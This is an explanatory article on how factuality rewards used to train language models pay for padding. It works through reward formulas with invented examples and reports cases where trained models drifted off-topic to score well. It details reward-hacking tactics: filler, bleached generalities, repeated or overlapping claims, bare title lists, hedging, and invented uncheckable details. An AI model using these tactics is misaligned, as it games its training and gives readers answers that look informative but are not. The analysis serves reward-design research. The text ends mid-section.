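# Padding Answers with Easy or Off-Topic True Claims to Raise Informativeness Rewards

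## Why factuality rewards also pay for informativeness

Large language models often mix true and false statements in one answer. One way to reduce these errors is reinforcement learning with a factuality reward. A program splits each answer into separate claims, looks for evidence on each one, and turns the results into a score that the model is trained to increase. A model can score well by making very few claims, so designers tend to add a term that rewards informativeness, meaning recall, number of claims or level of detail. With that term, a model can also raise its score by padding, which means adding true statements that do not help the reader.

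### Training on sampled answers

In this kind of training, the model writes its own answers to a question instead of copying a correct one. A reward function scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) sampled four answers per question in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Suppose three of the four earn 0.70 and the last earns 0.74, so the average is 0.71. The first three each have an "advantage" of −0.01 and become a little less probable. The last has an advantage of +0.03 and becomes a little more probable, whether or not 0.74 is a good score in itself.

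The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies small differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an extreme example. In a group of eight where seven answers tie and one scores slightly higher, the higher one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, however small the difference in score. One correct answer in a group with seven wrong ones would get the same advantage.

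Chen's team used a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that leaves out the division, so a small difference in score produces only a small update. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving it out improved results when rewards were noisy and close together. But small updates in the same direction over thousands of questions can still change a model a lot. If one more true sentence reliably raises the score a little, training will favour adding it.

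### From an answer to a score

Take the question "Why did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse?" and this invented answer:

> The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed on 7 November 1940, four months after it opened. A wind of about 40 miles per hour set the deck twisting until it broke apart. It was the longest suspension bridge in the world at the time. Its fate should humble every engineer.

VeriScore, a scoring method that Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, designed for long answers, would handle it in three steps.

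1. Extraction. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and writes out the checkable claims, each worded so that it makes sense alone. A checkable claim describes a single event or state in the world. Opinions, advice and fiction yield nothing. Here there are four claims: the date of the collapse, the four months since opening, the wind that twisted the deck apart, and the record length. The last sentence is an opinion and drops out.
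2. Evidence retrieval. Each claim becomes a Google query, and the program keeps up to ten results.
3. Verification. A language model compares the claim with the results and accepts it only if they back every part of it. The first three claims should pass. The fourth should fail, because the Golden Gate Bridge was longer.

T is the number of extracted claims, and S is the number of supported claims, meaning those the verifier finds backed by its evidence. Here T is 4 and S is 3. Factual precision is the share of claims that are supported, S/T, which is 0.75. The detail level is S, which is 3.

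"Supported" is narrower than "true". Human annotators checked 320 claims for Song and colleagues and found that search results supported 55% of them, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the rest. VeriScore puts contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" category, so an unsupported claim is usually one that a quick search neither confirmed nor contradicted. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a later audit with consistent results. On claims where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. This probably makes the scoring favour padding from the start, since a widely documented generality is easy to confirm and an obscure detail that answers the question may not be.

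*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), one of VeriScore's two well-known predecessors, split machine-written biographies into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. It checked them against Wikipedia and reported the share supported, counting every fact equally. In the version with human annotators, people first set aside facts unrelated to the prompt. This was often necessary for PerplexityAI, a search-based system that tended to copy search results even when they were irrelevant. The automated version checks all the facts without first removing unrelated ones.

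SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and covered subjects beyond biography. It also had a step that judged whether each claim was relevant enough to check. Song and colleagues left that step out of VeriScore, saying it was slow and threw away claims worth checking. That was a reasonable choice for a measurement tool, but it means VeriScore doesn't test whether a claim bears on the question. Chen and colleagues later cut VeriScore's time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds so that they could use it as a reward during training.

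### Why precision alone is a poor target

Suppose the model answers the bridge question with one sentence: "The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940." This answer makes one claim, which is supported, so its precision is 1.0. That is higher than the earlier answer's 0.75, even though the earlier answer explained what happened.

Chen and colleagues point out that an answer with one correct fact gets the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty correct facts and no errors, and the single fact is far easier to produce. Min and colleagues had already warned that their metric does not penalise a model for declining to answer or for stating few facts. They also found that facts late in an answer are less accurate than facts near the beginning, so stopping sooner should by itself raise a model's precision.

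An answer can also have high precision and still skip part of the story it tells. Min and colleagues give a short biography of Mary I of England that scores well on precision. It states that she lost her place in the line of succession and that her half-brother became king, but omits how she regained her place and took the throne.

In a comparison by Amatya's team, a model trained with a method called FAITH on questions with very short answers replied to requests for a biography with about three words. It had the highest average precision of the six models compared, 0.374 against 0.351 for the untrained model, but it averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer, against the untrained model's 12.

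Models do follow this incentive in training. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers only when every claim was supported, and the number of claims fell as accuracy rose.

### No list to measure against

The obvious remedy is to reward recall as well, which is the share of the facts a good answer should contain that appear in the answer. Measuring recall requires a list of those facts. An engineer could write one for the bridge question in a few minutes, covering the shallow deck, the steady wind and the self-reinforcing twisting, but a training set has thousands of questions, and most have no such list. Min and colleagues left recall to future work. Chen and colleagues say the difficulty is finding every relevant fact for a given question.

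So designers count claims instead. SAFE came with F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and an estimated recall. This recall is S/K, capped at 1, where S is the number of supported claims and K is a fixed number of expected claims. According to *HalluLens* (2025), the estimate rests on the answer lengths people prefer. VeriScore keeps the formula but sets K to the median number of claims that a pool of models produces in the subject area. With K at 20, the four-claim answer about the bridge, which has three supported claims, has a recall of 3/20. Seventeen more supported claims on any subject would raise it to 1.

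K comes from a pool of models, so it changes when the pool does. Amatya and colleagues rescored the same biographies with values of K from different pools, and the untrained model's F1@K fell from 0.442 at K = 5 to 0.331 at K = 29. Chen and colleagues consider K a semi-arbitrary constant and prefer to count S directly, both in their reported results and in the detail term of their reward. This removes the constant, but a plain count is no better at measuring whether the answer covers what the question calls for.

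The number of facts in an answer is a fair measure of completeness only when the prompt asks for every fact available. SAFE's own evaluations used such prompts. *FactAlign* (2024), which follows SAFE's procedure, adds a closing line to each prompt that asks for as many details and examples as possible. Most people who ask why a bridge fell down don't ask for this, but using the same count to reward answers to their questions assumes that they did.

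*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds a weakness in each of the usual proxies for informativeness. A model can inflate length with filler and claim counts with trivial facts. A count of supported claims does not distinguish central information from peripheral information, and a judge's overall preference between two answers does not identify what is missing.

### Padding, filler claims and useful context

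Here is a third invented answer to the bridge question:

> The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940. Tacoma is a city in Washington State. Washington became a state in 1889. Puget Sound is an inlet of the Pacific Ocean. A suspension bridge hangs its deck from cables. Steel is an alloy of iron and carbon. The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883. The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937.

Every sentence is true and easy to confirm, and the reader still does not know why the bridge collapsed.

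| Answer | T | S | Precision | Explains the collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four claims, one wrong | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | Yes, briefly |
| One safe sentence | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | No |
| Eight true sentences | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | No |

The two useless answers tie for first place when the reward measures only precision. Adding a reward for the number of supported claims gives the eight-sentence answer the highest score.

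Padding is content that raises an answer's reward without helping to answer the question. One kind is what Amatya and colleagues call a filler claim, which is supported but irrelevant to the question, such as the one about Brooklyn. A sentence that restates the date of the collapse in new words is also padding if the scorer counts it again, but it isn't filler because it is relevant. Training that drifts towards either kind is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

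Chen and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which a model recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question and scores very well on both precision and detail. They saw a milder version in their early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

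Other cases are harder to judge because good answers often include things the reader did not ask for. "The deck had rolled in light winds ever since the bridge opened" does not answer any part of the question as worded, but it helps explain the failure. A workable way to tell such context from padding is to delete the claim and check whether the reader would understand less of what they asked about, or be more likely to misread the answer or act on it wrongly. If deleting the claim would only lower the reward, it is padding.

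The test depends on both the claim and the rest of the answer. In the eight-sentence answer, the line about a deck hanging from cables is filler, but it would be context if it came before an explanation of why a light, shallow deck could twist. Labeling each claim on its own can miss this. The wording of the question also matters, since almost any fact about a person is relevant to "Tell me a bio of", while fewer facts are relevant to a "why" question.

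Researchers define relevance quite differently. For their audit, Amatya and colleagues told annotators to mark a claim irrelevant if it was mainly about something else, fell outside the scope of the prompt or added detail that the prompt had not asked for, and to choose "irrelevant" when unsure. This strict definition will exclude some useful context. Even with written rules, the two annotators agreed on only 84% of claims. The language model that did the same labelling was stricter still. Where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 99% of the claims it had marked relevant but only 55% of those it had marked irrelevant.

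The 2025 reward from Wang and colleagues instead favors added detail. A model judge applies the full penalty for low information density to an answer that covers the question with no extra details, half the penalty to one with some additional relevant information, and no penalty to a rich and comprehensive one. A related sentence that the question didn't ask for can therefore raise the score under this reward but count as filler under the audit's rule. *From Refuse to Richness* takes a middle course. It sorts the content of each answer into required points and optional ones, which are useful but not essential, and gives credit for the optional points only if the answer covers all the required ones.

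## How much each reward pays for one more claim

Most rewards for long answers are simple functions of S and T, so a designer can calculate how much padding will raise the reward before training. If an answer has 15 claims, 10 of them supported, and the model adds 10 filler claims that the verifier accepts, S rises from 10 to 20 and T from 15 to 25. The reader learns nothing more about what they asked, but every common score based on counting claims goes up.

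| Score | Before | After ten fillers | One more claim pays if its chance of support is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, S/T | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| Smoothed precision, S/(T+1) | 0.625 | 0.769 | 0.625 |
| Detail term, log(1+S) | 2.40 | 3.04 | 0 |
| F1@K with K = 20 | 0.571 | 0.889 | 0.286 |
| Claims divided by those in a 25-claim baseline answer | 0.60 | 1.00 | no minimum; false claims pay too |

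The last column matters because a model can't be sure which of its claims a verifier will accept. All of these figures come from applying published formulas to invented counts, not from measurement. The same is true of the other calculations below, except for numbers the text credits to a source.

### Smoothed precision

Chen and colleagues use a reward with three terms:

R = S/(T+1) + λ·log(1+S) + μ·W

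The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second rewards detail. W is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. Output that lacks the required reasoning and answer sections gets −1 instead. They tried λ at 0, 0.01 and 0.1, and set μ to 0.1 whenever they used the relevance term. Their main model uses λ = 0, so its reward has no detail term.

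The formula is still in use. *Only Say What You Know*, a 2026 paper on training models to state only what they know, uses a version of it to train a comparison model.

Suppose the model adds a claim that has probability q of being supported. T goes up by 1 for certain and S goes up by q on average, so the expected first term becomes (S+q)/(T+2). This beats S/(T+1) when

(S+q)(T+1) > S(T+2)

which simplifies to q > S/(T+1). In other words, a claim pays exactly when its chance of support is higher than the score the answer already has. If r is that score, the expected gain is (q − r)/(T+2).

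In the worked example, r is 0.625. A filler claim that is certain to pass adds 0.375/17, or about 0.022. A relevant but difficult claim with an even chance of passing subtracts about 0.007 on average. The term therefore rewards adding the fact about steel and discourages attempting the detail the reader wanted.

Amatya and colleagues write the term as P·T/(1+T), where P is precision, and point out that it grows with T at any fixed precision, so setting λ to 0 does not remove the incentive to make more claims. This is correct, but it explains only a small part of the gain from padding here. If precision had stayed at two thirds while T rose from 15 to 25, the score would have risen from 0.625 to 0.641. The other 0.128 of the gain comes from higher precision, because adding ten fillers makes the five unsupported claims a smaller share of the total. Removing the 1 from the denominator wouldn't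 prevent this, as the first row of the table shows.

The added 1 does matter for short answers. A single supported claim scores 1/2, and adding one true but irrelevant claim raises the score to 2/3. Plain precision would give 1.0 in both cases, so the 0.167 gain comes entirely from the smoothing.

Deleting one of the five unsupported claims raises the score by 0.042, nearly twice as much as adding a filler claim does, and deleting all five raises it to 0.909. But the model has to predict which claims will fail. Padding doesn't require this, and a model can also do both by cutting its doubtful claims and then adding safe ones.

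The same dilution affects other rewards based on a share of claims. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the share of claims that a judge finds verifiable and scores relevance separately. Adding an easily checked generality raises that share whenever another claim in the answer is not verifiable.

### Padding pays most where the model knows least

A filler claim that is certain to pass adds (1 − r)/(T+2) to the score, so it adds most when the current score is low. The table compares three answers. The first could be a biography of an obscure person the model barely knows. The last is close to the average answer from Chen and colleagues' main model, which had 29.0 supported and 10.8 unsupported claims.

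| S | T | S/(T+1) | Gain from ten fillers | Fillers needed to gain more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 0.125 | 0.34 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.625 | 0.14 | 6 |
| 29 | 40 | 0.707 | 0.06 | 22 |

The same ten sentences raise the reward almost six times as much in the first answer as in the last. This is awkward because the questions a model knows least about are the ones where it should say so and stop.

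The last column uses 0.1 because Chen and colleagues add that much for winning the relevance comparison, the only part of their reward that could count against padding. In the first two cases, ten filler claims earn more than 0.1, so the model would gain reward overall even if the padding turned a certain win into a certain loss.

The model usually has less than that to lose. The term adds 0.1 times the chance of winning to the average reward, so padding that cuts the chance from 50% to 30% lowers the average reward by 0.02. In the middle case, one filler claim is enough to offset that. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with this reward on a smaller budget, the judge preferred its answers about a third of the time, and the term contributed about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3. Such a model could lose at most about 0.03 of this term on average by padding.

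The comparison within each GRPO group weakens the term further. If all four answers lose to the reference, W is 0 for each of them, so the claim counts determine which one the training favors. This will be common on hard questions if the model rarely beats the reference there, and fillers also earn the most on those questions.

In an example from Amatya and colleagues, a model asked for a biography of a garden designer called Diego Suarez said it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The answer got nothing from the relevance term but 0.93 from smoothed precision, about what thirteen supported claims with no errors would earn. Across the biographies they studied, the average reward rose with the number of filler claims, as the formula predicts, though this is only a correlation between answers.

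### The detail term

One more supported claim raises the detail term, log(1+S), by log((S+2)/(S+1)), with natural logarithms. At S = 10 this increase is 0.087, or 0.0009 after weighting with λ = 0.01 and 0.0087 with λ = 0.1. The same claim adds 0.022 through smoothed precision. Ten filler claims add 0.144 through precision and either 0.006 (λ = 0.01) or 0.065 (λ = 0.1) through the detail term. In this example, a designer who sees padding with λ at 0.1 and sets λ to 0 would remove only about 30% of the added reward.

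Still, the detail term makes riskier claims worth including, because a supported claim now earns extra reward and an unsupported one is penalized no more than before. With λ at 0.1, the break-even chance in the worked example falls from 0.625 to about 0.54.

The detail term also continues to reward new claims after smoothed precision has nearly stopped rising. If an answer has 30 claims, all supported, adding another supported claim gains 0.001 from smoothed precision and 0.003 from the detail term. Because the detail term is logarithmic, each claim adds less than the one before, but the total has no maximum. For a model that already makes few mistakes, the detail term can therefore be the main incentive to write longer answers.

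### F1@K

The harmonic mean in F1@K simplifies to 2S/(T+K) as long as S is no larger than K. With K = 20, padding raises the worked example's score from 20/35 to 40/45.

An extra claim raises the expected F1@K score when q, its probability of being supported, is greater than S/(T+K), which is half the current score. This threshold is 0.286 in the worked example, so even a claim that is twice as likely to fail as to pass raises the expected score. Every claim adds 1 to the denominator of 35, and a supported claim also adds 2 to the numerator of 20. Among the scores in the table that check claims, F1@K gives the largest reward for fillers and has the lowest threshold for guesses, apart from the bare detail term.

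Each supported claim adds much less to the reward once S reaches K. In the worked example, the first filler claim adds 0.040 and the tenth adds 0.025, but an eleventh would add only 0.005. From then on, a claim needs about an 80% chance of support to raise the expected reward, because that is the answer's precision at that point. A supported claim beyond K still raises the reward unless the answer has no unsupported claims.

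The choice of K therefore determines how much padding raises the reward. Amatya and colleagues got values of K from 5 to 29 with different pools of models. In the worked example, ten fillers add 0.089 to the reward when K is 5 and 0.286 when K is 29. A low K removes much of the incentive to pad, but also much of the incentive to add useful detail, because the formula does not distinguish between them. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures recall against a checklist of expected facts, so claims outside the list do not raise it.

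A large K leads to long answers. *FactAlign* trains on answers labeled desirable or undesirable, and an answer counts as desirable if its F1@100 is above 0.75. Even an answer with no errors needs at least 61 supported claims to pass. Padding changes the label only if it raises the score past that threshold. For example, an answer with 60 claims, 55 of them supported, scores 0.69 and fails, but adding ten true filler claims raises it to 0.76. The same ten would not change the label of the worked example, whose score would rise from 0.17 to 0.32.

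*FactAlign* also labels individual sentences, accepting one only if all its statements are supported. A sentence of safe generalities is likely to be accepted, while one that answers a hard question but gets a date wrong is rejected.

### Rewards where one error costs everything

Some rewards give no partial credit for accuracy. Wang and colleagues (2025) use

R = A − 0.2·(format penalty) − 0.2·(information density penalty)

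where A is 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise. Fillers can't dilute an error here, because a single unsupported claim sets A to 0 however many true ones surround it. Wang and colleagues also tried S/T in place of A, which would bring the dilution back.

The density penalty rewards length because it shrinks as an answer adds relevant detail. It has three levels and a weight of 0.2, so each step up in detail adds 0.1 to the score. If all the claims hold, a complete and concise explanation of why the bridge collapsed scores 0.8, and the same explanation with plenty of background scores 1.0, even though the background doesn't help a reader who wanted only the explanation.

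Adding claims to earn the extra 0.2 is risky because one bad claim loses the full 1. If reaching the top grade takes ten more claims, and each passes independently with probability q, adding them raises the expected reward only if q¹⁰ is greater than 0.8, so each claim needs about a 98% chance of passing. Few details about an obscure subject are that safe, but widely documented generalities are, so this reward favors them even though it has no term that counts claims. The judge is supposed to credit only relevant additions, which ought to exclude facts about the Brooklyn Bridge, but a safe remark about suspension bridges in general might well be credited.

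The judge prompt in the paper's appendix doesn't match this description. Under that prompt, the judge scores completeness from 0 to 2, giving a 2 only to an explanation that is "complete, clear, and concise" and a 1 to one that is overly verbose. If the three scores correspond to the three penalty levels, an overlong answer gets a reward 0.1 lower than a concise one. The choice between the two scales matters for anyone reusing the reward, because they push answer length in opposite directions.

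Wang and colleagues also tested a cruder reward to stop answers from shrinking. This reward is the number of claims in the answer divided by the number in the untrained model's answer, capped at 1. It counts every claim, supported or not, so an invented claim raises it as much as a true one. If the untrained model's answer has 25 claims, which is close to the untrained models' averages on one of the benchmarks, each extra claim adds 0.04 before weighting.

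Only A can discourage invented claims, but it does so very unevenly. The worked example already has five unsupported claims, so A is 0 and a sixth would not lower the reward. For an answer with no errors, A means that adding any doubtful claim lowers the expected reward. If the ratio has a weight of 0.2, like the penalties, a claim adds 0.008 to the reward and must have more than a 99.2% chance of being supported to be worth including. In training, the ratio lengthened answers but considerably reduced accuracy.

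The same split appears in a comparison reward that Wang and colleagues built for *From Refuse to Richness* in 2026. They kept Chen and colleagues' detail and relevance terms, each with a weight of 0.1, but replaced smoothed precision with an all-or-nothing term and counted sentences instead of claims. If an answer has ten supported sentences and no errors, one more sentence adds 0.009 to the reward if it passes and subtracts 1 if it fails, so it needs about a 99.1% chance of passing to be worth adding. After the first error, any sentence with some chance of passing is worth adding, because another failure doesn't lower the reward.

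All-or-nothing accuracy terms thus remove the largest reward for padding, which comes from diluting errors. But once an answer has failed the accuracy test, nothing offsets the informativeness reward for adding more claims. This may be the case for most answers to hard questions.

### Rewards for each sentence

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, RLFH, in which the model being trained also judges its own statements. It grades each statement for truth, using reference documents, and for usefulness on a scale from 5 ("answers the question") down to 2 ("supplementary facts") and 1 ("useless or not relevant"). In principle, the usefulness grades allow the reward to be lower for filler than for substance.

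Two formulas turn these grades into rewards. Each statement earns f·|g|, where f is a value for its truth grade and g a value for its usefulness grade. Each sentence also earns

1.2·log(1 + max(−0.9, sum of g))

with the sum taken over its statements. Training adds up these rewards across the answer. The values of f and g differ between the two models that Wen and colleagues trained, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A sentence with one correct statement earns the following in total:

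| Usefulness grade of the statement | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 5, answers the question | 1.54 | 1.19 |
| 2, supplementary | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| 1, useless or not relevant | −0.18 | −0.11 |

This reward penalizes true but useless statements, which none of the claim counts above do. Padding with supplementary sentences, which are one grade higher, still raises the reward. It takes two supplementary sentences with the Llama values, or ten with the Qwen values, to earn more than one sentence that answers the question.

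The logarithm is meant to make each additional statement add less reward, but it restarts with every sentence. With the Llama values, ten supplementary facts earn 3.5 in a single sentence and 6.8 when spread over ten sentences. A model can therefore avoid most of the reduction by writing short sentences.

The Qwen values also reward some unsupported statements. The reward multiplies the truth value by the size of the usefulness value, so errors in supplementary statements lower it only slightly. A supplementary statement that the judge can't verify loses 0.10 for truth and gains 0.11 for informativeness, a net gain of 0.01.

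Whether a filler claim raises the reward under RLFH therefore depends on whether the judge rates it 1 or 2. "The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883" could plausibly get either rating in an answer about the Tacoma Narrows, and the judge is the same model that is being trained on the reward.

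## The kinds of padding and how each passes the checks

A factuality reward can stop a useless sentence in up to three places. The extractor could produce no claims from it, the verifier could reject its claims, or a judge that reads the whole answer could mark the answer down. Most padding passes the verifier because search results support its claims. The verifier may also have no way to compare a claim with the question. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), the prompt for checking claims for a VeriScore reward gives the model search results and one claim, but not the question. The extraction prompt includes the question, but instructs the model to take claims only from the answer.

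### Changing the subject

The Leon Wildes answer, which drifted into immigration law, is the simplest case. Every statement about the law is a checkable claim with plenty of evidence online, so extraction and verification both work as designed.

Amatya and colleagues collected five more answers of this type from a model they had trained with Chen and colleagues' reward, without its relevance term. All five were responses to requests for a biography.

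| Person asked about | What the answer is mostly about | Smoothed precision |
|---|---|---|
| Diego Suarez, garden designer | What garden designers do | 0.93 |
| Shaolin, humorist | The Shaolin Temple in China | 0.84 |
| Alexandre Hohagen | The origins of his first name and surname | 0.75 |
| Kubota Beisen | Japanese art of the Edo and Meiji periods | 0.74 |
| Rangi Te Kanawa | The soprano Kiri Te Kanawa | 0.67 |

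The same model's biographies had an average precision of 0.36, so all five non-answers scored far above a typical attempt at an answer.

The answers aren't dishonest, since each one admits somewhere that the model knows little or nothing about the person. The suggestion of Kiri Te Kanawa might even help a reader who had mixed up the names. But the admission adds nothing to the reward. If the model had apologized and stopped, both S and the smoothed precision would have been 0.

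Only the judging step can catch this, because it requires comparing the answer with the question. When Amatya's team ran the judge on these five answers, it preferred none of them to the reference answer. The judge was right each time, but its verdict counts for at most 0.1.

### Facts true of nearly anything in the category

The Diego Suarez answer says that garden designers plan gardens with the climate, soil type and desired look in mind. VeriScore's extractor turned that one sentence into four claims: garden designers design and plan gardens, they consider the climate, they consider the soil, and they aim for a certain aesthetic. The verifier accepted all four, though they apply to any garden designer.

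Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, call a claim "bleached" if it is very likely to be true of any member of the subject's category. Their examples for a biography include claims that the person exists, breathes or is famous. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text can easily exceed 80% factual precision without conveying any substantial knowledge. This padding passes the extraction step because a fact that everyone could guess counts as one claim, the same as a fact that took research.

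A bleached claim about the person is harder to catch than one about the profession. In another biography that Amatya and colleagues examined, the model wrote that the singer Mindy Smith "has been performing at festivals and venues across the United States". VeriScore marked this as supported, though it would fit almost any touring musician in the country. Under the audit's rules, any fact about a person's career is relevant to a biography, so this isn't a filler claim. A relevance check would probably keep it, even though the reader learns almost nothing from it.

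General statements are also a natural choice for an uncertain model, because "The bridge had design problems" is much less likely to be wrong than a claim that names the problem. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a model trained on VeriScore tended to write high-level, trivially true descriptions where a model trained on their own reward gave details.

### Restating the question and repeating facts

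Some sentences add no information beyond what is in the question. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measure these in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They train models to answer from retrieved passages, and the usual reward is the share of sentences that a checker finds supported by those passages. They also run the checker with the question in place of the passages, and call a sentence vacuous if the checker still finds it supported. For a question about a song, "The song was released" is vacuous.

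Before any training, about a fifth of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote on one of Pham and colleagues' benchmarks were vacuous. Many of these are presumably harmless, since people often restate a question when answering it. But the reward credits them like any other supported sentence. GRPO makes this worse by giving every sentence the advantage of the answer it appears in. In their samples, GRPO would have reinforced 58.8% of the vacuous sentences whose probability it changed, compared with 75.5% of the sentences that the model wrote itself and that the passages supported.

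Whether training increases vacuous sentences depends on what else is easy for the model to produce. Under the plain reward, their share fell slightly, from 21.5% to 18.1%, because copying sentences from the passages was easier. When Pham's team added a penalty for copying, the vacuous share rose to 67.4%, and the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

Repetition passes the checks at the extraction step, where a scorer can count each rewording of a fact as a separate supported claim. Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to state something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami and repeat it in different words. It replied that Rami is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and is a player in a football league. Counted this way, a biography of Joe Biden that says "Biden is a human" ten times has perfect precision.

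Jiang and colleagues trace this to extractors that work through an answer piece by piece and then join the lists, without comparing claims across the whole answer. The faster version of VeriScore that Chen and colleagues built for training sends the extraction requests for all sentences in one batch. That saves time, but the extractor can't use the claims from one sentence to avoid repeats in the next.

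The extractor can create repeats by itself, too. From a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, VeriScore extracted that she "was a community leader" and also that she "was an community leader", and it counted both as supported. Jiang and colleagues give a less obvious example, a sentence saying that Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969. It can break into four claims:

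- Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969.
- He was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission.
- He was the Command Module Pilot.
- He was a pilot.

If the first claim is true, so are the other three, and the model gets credit four times for one fact. Overlap can also hide a mistake. If the model had written 1968, the first claim would fail and the other three would pass, so a sentence with a wrong date would have a precision of 0.75. If the extractor had kept only the full claim, the sentence's precision would be 0.

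A model could benefit from this by learning to write sentences that split into many overlapping claims, and a person reading the answer might not notice any repetition. Noisy extraction makes it hard to measure how often this happens. When Amatya and colleagues ran the scorer twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

### Lists of trivia and bare titles

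The Mindy Smith biography also included a list of her releases. VeriScore's extractor returned "One Moment More", "It's That Time Again" and "Come to Jesus" as separate claims, and the verifier marked all three as supported, although they are only titles and don't assert anything. The verifier rejected the sentence introducing the list, which said that Smith has released several singles.

Both extraction and verification failed here. VeriScore is supposed to extract claims that make sense on their own, and a song title doesn't. The verifier then had to judge whether search results "support" a title, and it apparently marked the title as supported because it appeared in them. In the human audit of 300 extracted claims, both annotators judged that 24 were not claims. The audit deliberately balanced supported and unsupported claims and relevant and irrelevant ones, so this 8% doesn't estimate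 the rate among extracted claims in general.

Lists of names work in a similar way, except that they can produce real claims. The answer about garden designers mentions Gertrude Jekyll, Russell Page and Piet Oudolf as well-known examples, and the one about Kubota Beisen lists Hokusai, Hiroshige and Yokoyama Taikan. Chen, Asai and colleagues prompt the model to extract as many claims as possible and to split lists into separate claims, so three names in one short sentence become three claims. An explanation of the same length about how the wind made the Tacoma Narrows deck twist might yield only one.

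The judging step is less effective against this kind of padding than against a change of subject. A list of songs belongs in a singer's biography, so a judge that compares whole answers is unlikely to penalize it. The problem is the reward, because a scorer that counts claims gives each song title as much credit as a sentence about the singer's life.

### Specific details that nobody can check

The padding described so far is true. A model can also add details so specific that no source confirms or refutes them, and those may well be false. Suppose the model invented a toll collector called Harold Pruitt and wrote, in its answer about the bridge, that he felt the deck move at 7:15 that morning. The sentence sounds researched, but a search would find nothing about him.

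The effect on the reward depends on how the verifier treats missing evidence. For example, an answer might have 15 claims, of which search results support 10, contradict 1 and leave 4 unsettled. The table shows the effect of adding ten details that nobody can check.

| Treatment of a claim without evidence | Score used | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as unsupported | Supported claims / all claims | 0.67 | 0.40 |
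| Never extract it | Supported claims / all claims | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Penalize only contradictions, claim by claim | Claims not contradicted / all claims | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Penalize only contradictions, whole answer | 1 if nothing is contradicted, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

VeriScore uses the first treatment, the only one in the table that penalizes invented claims. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recommends the same rule for judging AI-generated research ideas. A judge that reads only the final text can't detect whether anyone checked a claim against the literature, and giving the judge a search tool didn't solve the problem. The paper concludes that the judge should mark any claim it can't match as unsupported, even if nothing refuted it.

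The second treatment is often a side effect of sensible extraction rules. The prompt from Chen, Asai and colleagues leaves out personal experiences, advice and speculation that no documentation or user discussion reports. A detail in one of those forms raises neither S nor T, so it isn't penalized. The rule is also hard to apply because extraction comes before the search, so the extractor has to guess what the documentation contains. The prompt asks for the factual claim underlying a hedged statement such as "this may be caused by", but only if a source could back it up. A model could therefore avoid some checks by turning doubtful facts into vague possibilities. *PReMISE* (2026), a paper about rubrics for model judges, lists strategic hedging throughout an answer, so that it makes no verifiable claim, as one sign that the answer is exploiting a rubric.

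Padding passes most easily when a reward penalizes only contradictions. In the main reward from Chen, Asai and colleagues, a model compares the whole answer with retrieved text and gives 1 unless it finds a contradiction. They instruct the model to give the full score to an answer that contains information absent from the documents but doesn't conflict with them. To check an answer, the team retrieved only eight chunks of 512 tokens from up to ten web pages saved for each training prompt. The claim about Harold Pruitt therefore receives no penalty unless one of those chunks identifies who was at the toll booth.

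Invented detail that no document contradicts goes unpenalized, but it can't raise the score, because an answer with no contradictions already gets 1. Each addition also risks conflicting with a document. That may be why this kind of padding didn't become dominant in training. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Most of what disappeared was content that the evaluation couldn't support.

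The same rule does reward invention when it is applied claim by claim, as the third row of the table shows. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried this version, and their model exploited it with true statements that were less relevant to the question. They don't report a rise in invented detail. True generalities are safer than invented details because nothing will ever contradict them.

### Whether judges prefer unverifiable detail

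A whole-answer judge usually has no search tool, so it can't check a confidently stated name or reference. If judges give higher scores for such details, the part of the reward added to discourage padding could encourage this kind of padding.

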